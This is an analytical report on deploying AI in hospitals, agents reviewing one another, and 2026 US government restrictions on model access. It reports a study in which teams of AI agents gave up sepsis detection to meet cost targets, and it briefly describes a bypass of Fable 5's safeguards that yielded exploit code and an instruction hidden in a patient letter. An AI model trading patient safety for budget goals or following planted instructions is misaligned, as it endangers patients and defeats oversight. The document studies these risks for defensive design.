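The last three rows are optimistic. Two doctors will tend to miss the same plausible errors, and software will mostly catch the obvious ones, leaving the harder ones for the doctor. A more accurate model may also make doctors less alert. If only 0.1% of drafts contained an error but doctors then caught 35% instead of 70%, 1.3 errors a day would get through. A tenfold improvement in the model would then reduce the number of errors reaching patients by less than a factor of five.

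Doctors would also need a combined 100 hours a day to review 2,000 drafts at three minutes each. A hospital that bought the assistant to save time will be tempted to shorten these reviews, and the computer will record the same approval whether a doctor reads a draft carefully or just clicks quickly.

The hospital can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in some drafts and removing them before anything reaches a patient. It can also make checking easier by linking each statement to its source in the record. Ordinary code can compare the medicines in the draft with the patient's drug chart and block signing until the doctor resolves any difference. These measures are more likely to help than a reminder to be careful, since the doctors in Pakistan had already received 20 hours of training.

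### When agents check one another

Because human review is slow, some organisations will want agents to review one another's work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this when the stakes are moderate, but a recent experiment gives reason to doubt that it is reliable.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents that used the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average.

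No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445. The task therefore measured how much safety the agents would give up to save money.

Each team had one manager and eight coders, who each wrote part of the program. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A good result on one task therefore does not show that a team will be safe on another.

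Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix it, because the fault lay outside their assigned part. Across all five models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than the team. After the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the difference fell to 4 points.

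Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped partly, and only with some models. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, helped more but gave uneven results. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. Even this combination left an 8-point gap with one model in the news task.

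The study tested only Claude models, and two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. It also used the single agent as its standard, although a single agent may not make the right trade-off either. Reviewing parts of a program differs from voting on one proposed payment, so the results do not refute the agencies' advice. They still suggest that an organisation should test whether its reviewing agents catch errors before counting them as a safeguard.

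The safety lead also conflicts with least privilege, because an agent that can change anything could do great damage if someone tricked it. A hospital could instead let the lead read everything and block a release, but leave repairs to other agents or staff. The study did not test this arrangement, so the hospital would have to test it itself.

### A hospital assistant that could also order medicines

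Suppose a hospital uses an assistant that drafts discharge summaries, and the supplier now offers to let it order medicines too. The table shows how supporters of each of the five views might set it up.

| View | Permissions | Approval | Logs | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing security programme | Its own registered identity; read access to records on the wards that use it; no ordering until tests are complete | A named clinical owner approves the launch and each new model version; a doctor signs every draft | Prompts, records opened and doctors' edits, all protected as patient data | Staff write summaries from a template and practise doing so |
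| Untrusted model | One patient's record per session, with no outside connection; a separate tool prepares orders | A doctor signs each order after ordinary code checks the dose, allergies and interactions | Every tool call, including those that the software refused | Staff disable the assistant's login, and the prescribing system works without it |
| Verified access | Drafting for any customer; ordering only for hospitals that the provider has checked | The provider approves the hospital, and the hospital approves individual staff | The provider may keep requests, so the contract must cover patient data | A second supplier, in case the provider withdraws access |
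| Broad access | Any hospital may sign up, or run an open-weight model itself | A clinician reviews medical recommendations, as the usage policy requires | The provider looks for misuse, and the hospital for clinical errors | A local model or manual work |
| Public law | Drafting may fall outside device rules; ordering without a doctor would probably need a regulator's permission | The law sets which decisions need a clinician | Records kept for a minimum period; serious incidents reported to a regulator | A duty to stop using an unsafe system |

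The first two views are the most useful in this case. Checking the hospital's identity helps little, because the main danger is an honest hospital giving a patient the wrong medicine. Under broad access, the hospital must do most of the clinical checking itself. A legal duty could add an outside test of the whole product, which few hospitals could do alone.

The main design choice is whether the assistant that writes the summary can also change the drug chart. Suppose a patient came in with internal bleeding, and the doctors stopped apixaban, a medicine that prevents blood clots. But an old letter from the family doctor still lists the drug. The assistant relies on that letter and tells the patient to keep taking apixaban.

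If the assistant can only write drafts, the error can be caught at several points. Code compares the draft with the drug chart, flags that apixaban is missing from the chart and prompts the doctor to resolve the difference. Even if the doctor misses the warning, a pharmacist may notice the error when preparing the patient's medicines.

If the assistant can also place orders, it may add apixaban to the chart. The summary and the chart then agree, so the code finds nothing wrong, and the pharmacist sees an order that looks normal. The same would happen if somebody hid an instruction in the letter. Requiring a doctor to sign each order would help, but the studies suggest that doctors would miss some of these errors, especially at the end of a long list.

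The hospital should therefore keep drafting separate from ordering medicines. The drafting assistant should be able to read the chart but not change it. A separate tool could turn a doctor's own choice of medicine into an order, with the drug, dose and duration in fixed fields that code can check. The log should record which letter or note each medicine came from, so that investigators can find other patients affected by the same kind of mistake.

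If the supervised orders go well, the hospital could let the ordering tool act alone on a narrow group of them, where the law allows. The tool might start by renewing low-risk medicines at unchanged doses for patients whose recent test results are normal. Code would enforce those limits, a pharmacist would review a daily sample, and after a serious error every order would go back to a doctor. Doctors should keep control of emergency treatment and new prescriptions for blood thinners and opioids, because a mistake in these orders can kill a patient before anyone reviews the log.

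## Who decides who may use a model, and for what?

A hospital can decide which records its assistant may open, but it could lose access to the model at short notice. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company switched both off for every customer. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company tried to forbid two military uses of its models.

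### The claims of provider, deployer and state

The provider knows the model best. When outsiders found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic compared the results with those from at least eight other models and trained a better filter in about two weeks, which no hospital could have done. But a provider loses money if it judges its own product too dangerous to sell, so its technical opinion is never fully neutral.

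The deployer is responsible for how the model is used. A hospital that deploys an assistant, for example, knows its patients, sets the assistant's permissions and has to answer for a wrong prescription. It can also judge local details that outside rule-makers don't see, such as whether a pharmacist checks every order at night. But it has much less reason to think about what people elsewhere might do with the same model.

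The state can act for people who have no contract with anyone, such as the patients of a clinic that criminals attack using a model. It may have secret intelligence about attackers, it can bind all companies equally, and voters and courts can correct it. Anthropic accepts much of this argument, writing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Those conditions matter because voters and courts can't easily correct a decision when they don't know the reasons for it.

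### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order provides for four steps (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber skills and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.
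3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than a month.

Keeping tests secret prevents developers from training a model to do well on the specific questions, but it also makes the result hard for them to predict. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the head of an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision.

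The order describes the scheme as voluntary, and one clause rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so an organisation refused trusted partner status would need some other law to sue under.

A separate section could benefit small American deployers by requiring officials to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

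### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. As with the later versions, Fable was public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models kept working.

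The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

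Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others shared its view. Alex Stamos, who later assessed Cathedral's intrusion, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Anonymous sources have suggested another motive, that officials feared a group linked to China might use the bypass to reach Mythos's capabilities. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats this as unconfirmed. If officials had such intelligence, the order may have been more reasonable than it looked, but the public cannot tell whether they did.

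On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the government had approved each one. OpenAI described the government's role more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), saying that it had started with a small group at the government's request and had told officials which customers were taking part. It also said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others who need them.

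Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government had let Mythos 5 return to a set of US organisations. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than the public version, therefore came back first. This order makes more sense if officials were worried about who could use the model than if they were mainly worried about the model itself, since they could examine a short list of users.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. The department wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported bypass more than 99% of the time but also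 interrupted ordinary developers' harmless coding work more often.

### From July to December

The government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the limited release. It finished the framework for future models in early August but did not publish it.

People briefed at the White House described parts of the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the models must stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and companies were told to submit models close to their final form. It was unclear who would count as a trusted partner or whether any foreign government could.

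Trump's AI framework leaves out open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes an interviewee, Hoefer, who called the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and said that limits on the use of Chinese models were being negotiated separately. A review before release would be more useful for the strongest open models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall an open model once it is released. But Chinese developers have little reason to ask the NSA to review their models.

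In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules over open-source developers, most of whom haven't. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found the same on 13 October. Conner adds that outsiders don't know whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

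The government also still helps choose users, since Anthropic reviews applicants for the top tier of its cyber programme with US officials.

### Voluntary in name?

Critics on the right and left think the order has become a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, made that argument in *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026). The liberal Center for American Progress agrees in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which contrasts the order's promise not to license models with the export controls that followed ten days later.

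The promise did not formally conflict with the government's action against Anthropic. It limits only what officials may do under one section of the order, and the government used export controls, a separate power, to take Anthropic's models offline. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system that no statute authorizes. That may be true of the order, but the government has little need for a permit system if it can use export controls to take a model offline.

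The best evidence for coercion is that OpenAI, which had planned an open launch, accepted a limited release two weeks after Anthropic lost its models. The evidence from Meta is more mixed. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in late June Meta had not yet agreed to submit its models, and that the White House publicly pressed it to join. This pressure fell short of a ban, but a company that has just seen a rival lose its best product may not feel free to refuse.

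The arrangement has the main effect of a licence, because companies wait for approval, but it lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that a good licensing law would include. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional veto. To show why secrecy matters, it imagines the government giving one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refusing the other's.

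### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) is the most detailed proposal for fixing the order. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake, and that there are no criteria for trusted partners.

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the department, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on the developers' money. The Federation also proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Federal agencies would still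 make the final decisions.

The research centres would be independent of AI companies but not of the government. They depend on federal sponsors, often the Defense Department, and the NSA is part of that department. A centre might hesitate to contradict the agency that pays for its work. This would matter less if a centre had to put its finding in writing and the NSA had to explain, at least to Congress, why it rejected the finding.

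In June, the proposal would have helped more with the selection of OpenAI's first 20 customers than with the export controls on Fable 5. With published criteria, a hospital or a power company would have known whether it had any chance of being selected, and it would have been harder to choose partners for political reasons. But an assessor attached to the order would not automatically have had a say over Fable 5, because the Commerce Department acted under export controls. An outside laboratory could probably have established within days whether other models produced the same exploit, but Congress or the president would have to require such a check for export orders too.

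An additional assessor also takes time. If open-weight models are about five months behind, a 30-day review uses up about a fifth of the lead that restricted access gives defenders, unless some defenders get the model during the review. The Federation considers the extra burden manageable because the centres already have what they need. To keep it manageable, the assessors should finish within the existing 30 days.

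Publishing the criteria for partners is the easier half, because it would not reveal the classified tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI already publish conditions for their own programmes. A criterion such as "maintains software that hospitals depend on" is also hard to fake. The Federation's proposal would still let the government ignore a sound assessment, so it complements the judicial review that the Center for American Progress wants but can't replace it.

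### The dispute over military uses

While the June orders were about who could use a model, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over how a customer could use one. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

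In a social media post on 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. In a later post, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) points out that neither post cited any legal authority. The formal designations followed in March.

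The government's case starts from the democratic principle that the law and elected officials decide what the armed forces may do. On this view, a contractor that reserves a veto is trying to make military policy. The Trump administration accused Anthropic of doing that, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). It also defended the supply-chain risk label on national security grounds, as MeriTalk reports. A commander would not want a weapon system to refuse an order because its supplier had changed the software.

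Anthropic answers that it offered the Pentagon nearly everything and that the label was punishment for disagreeing. In its October petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the Pentagon's reading of the law gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also says he did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

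The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else. It had an alternative, since OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic. The argument is a weaker reason for the label, which also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic's two limits might protect people, but nobody elected the company to set them. The supplier that replaces it may set none, whereas a law on autonomous weapons would apply to every supplier.

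### Two designations, two rulings

The Pentagon used two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that the dispute over the designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code went to a federal court in California. The dispute over the designation under section 4713 of title 41 went straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

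| Date in 2026 | California, section 3252 | Washington, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge temporarily blocks the designation | |
| 8 April | | Court refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Judge rules it unlawful | |
| 25 September | | Court upholds it, two to one |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She found it hard to reconcile a real fear of sabotage with the Pentagon's continued efforts to work with Anthropic after labelling it.

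The judges in Washington deferred more to the government. At the hearing in May, two of the three questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In September the majority found "ample support" for the designation, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that both judges in the majority accepted the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to integrate Claude posed a national security risk. Judge Henderson dissented.

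Both rulings can stand because they concern separate decisions under separate laws. The government made this point after losing in California, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Neither court had to decide whether an AI company may forbid the use of its models in autonomous weapons.

The Washington ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The effects have been narrower than the February order. After the first rulings, MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and that defence contractors could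 use Claude in their other business. In September the company was still adding models to its government service, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*.

The dispute exposes a general problem with usage policies. A provider enforces its policy by keeping some control over the model, and a customer that distrusts the provider may see this control as a danger. A ministry or hospital outside the United States could see any American provider's control the same way, and could also worry that the US government can give the provider orders.

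### Deployers abroad

A deployer outside the United States has the least influence over these decisions. It can't vote there, and under the June directive its staff lost access because of their nationality, regardless of what they used the model for. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the question of who may use these models as moving from open politics into national security.

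Being a US ally only partly helps a country get access to the newest models. In June, the EU and several European governments joined an American effort to secure AI supply chains while the White House was restricting their access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concludes that allies will count as trusted partners only in some cases.

The next order may also be narrower. If providers learn to check nationality reliably, they could keep a restricted model running for Americans and cut off only foreigners. American customers would then have less reason to complain, and the ban might last longer than 18 days. An American hospital with foreign doctors would have to decide which staff could still use the assistant. After the directive, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of their AI users, in *AI Company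 Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

### Planning for a model that disappears

Suppose a hospital group produces 2,000 discharge summaries a day with an assistant that saves doctors five minutes on each. If the model were unavailable for 18 days, the doctors would need 3,000 extra hours, equal to about 21 more doctors working eight hours every day. Patients would probably wait longer to go home, and some summaries would be late.

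Which fallback works depends on why the model disappeared.

| Event | Older model, same provider | Same model through another cloud service | Another American provider | Open-weight model on the hospital's machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export order on one new model, as in June | Works | Fails | Works | Works |
| Ban on one provider, as for the Pentagon's contractors | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
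| Ban on foreign use of all American hosted models (has not happened) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Provider retires the model | Works for a while | Usually fails | Works | Works |

Switching to one of Anthropic's older models would have been enough in June, since those stayed available. A deployer that uses the newest model only where it needs the extra ability therefore loses less if that model is withdrawn. Buying Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft did not help, because their cloud services lost access too.

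Adding a second American provider protects a deployer less than it appears to, because one government action can affect both providers. If each provider had a 5% chance of a sudden ban in any year and the bans were unrelated, the deployer would lose both in about 0.25% of years. If half of each provider's risk came from government action that hit both, that figure would be about 2.6%, ten times as high. In June, OpenAI's newest model was restricted within two weeks of Anthropic's, although GPT-5.5 remained on sale.

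A local open-weight model covers the most cases, and the August framework does not restrict open models after their release. The hospital would have to accept a model some months behind the best and pay for machines it hopes not to need. If it chose a Chinese model, it would also have to watch for separate restrictions being discussed in Washington.

No contract could have kept Fable 5 running on the evening of 12 June, because Anthropic had to obey the directive. A contract can still reduce the damage. A critical service should ask for:

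- notice of a government restriction as soon as the law allows;
- an immediate right to move to an older model at no extra cost, and to stop paying for the missing one;
- a minimum period before the provider retires a version;
- copies of its instructions, test cases and logs in a form that another system can read;
- the name of every model inside a product it buys from someone else.

The last term matters because a hospital may depend on Claude without having any contract with Anthropic. The Pentagon dispute exposed a similar problem for contractors. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) advised them to review their contracts immediately and warned that a government customer or main contractor might tell them to stop using Anthropic's products. A supplier that has never listed the models it uses would struggle to comply or to prove that it had complied.

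The deployer should test its fallback before needing it. Many models are much easier to trick than the best ones, so a hospital that switches its agent to a weaker model overnight should also reduce the agent's permissions, for example by letting it draft summaries but not prepare orders. The hospital could run the fallback on a few wards for a day every few months, and let another ward practise working without any model.
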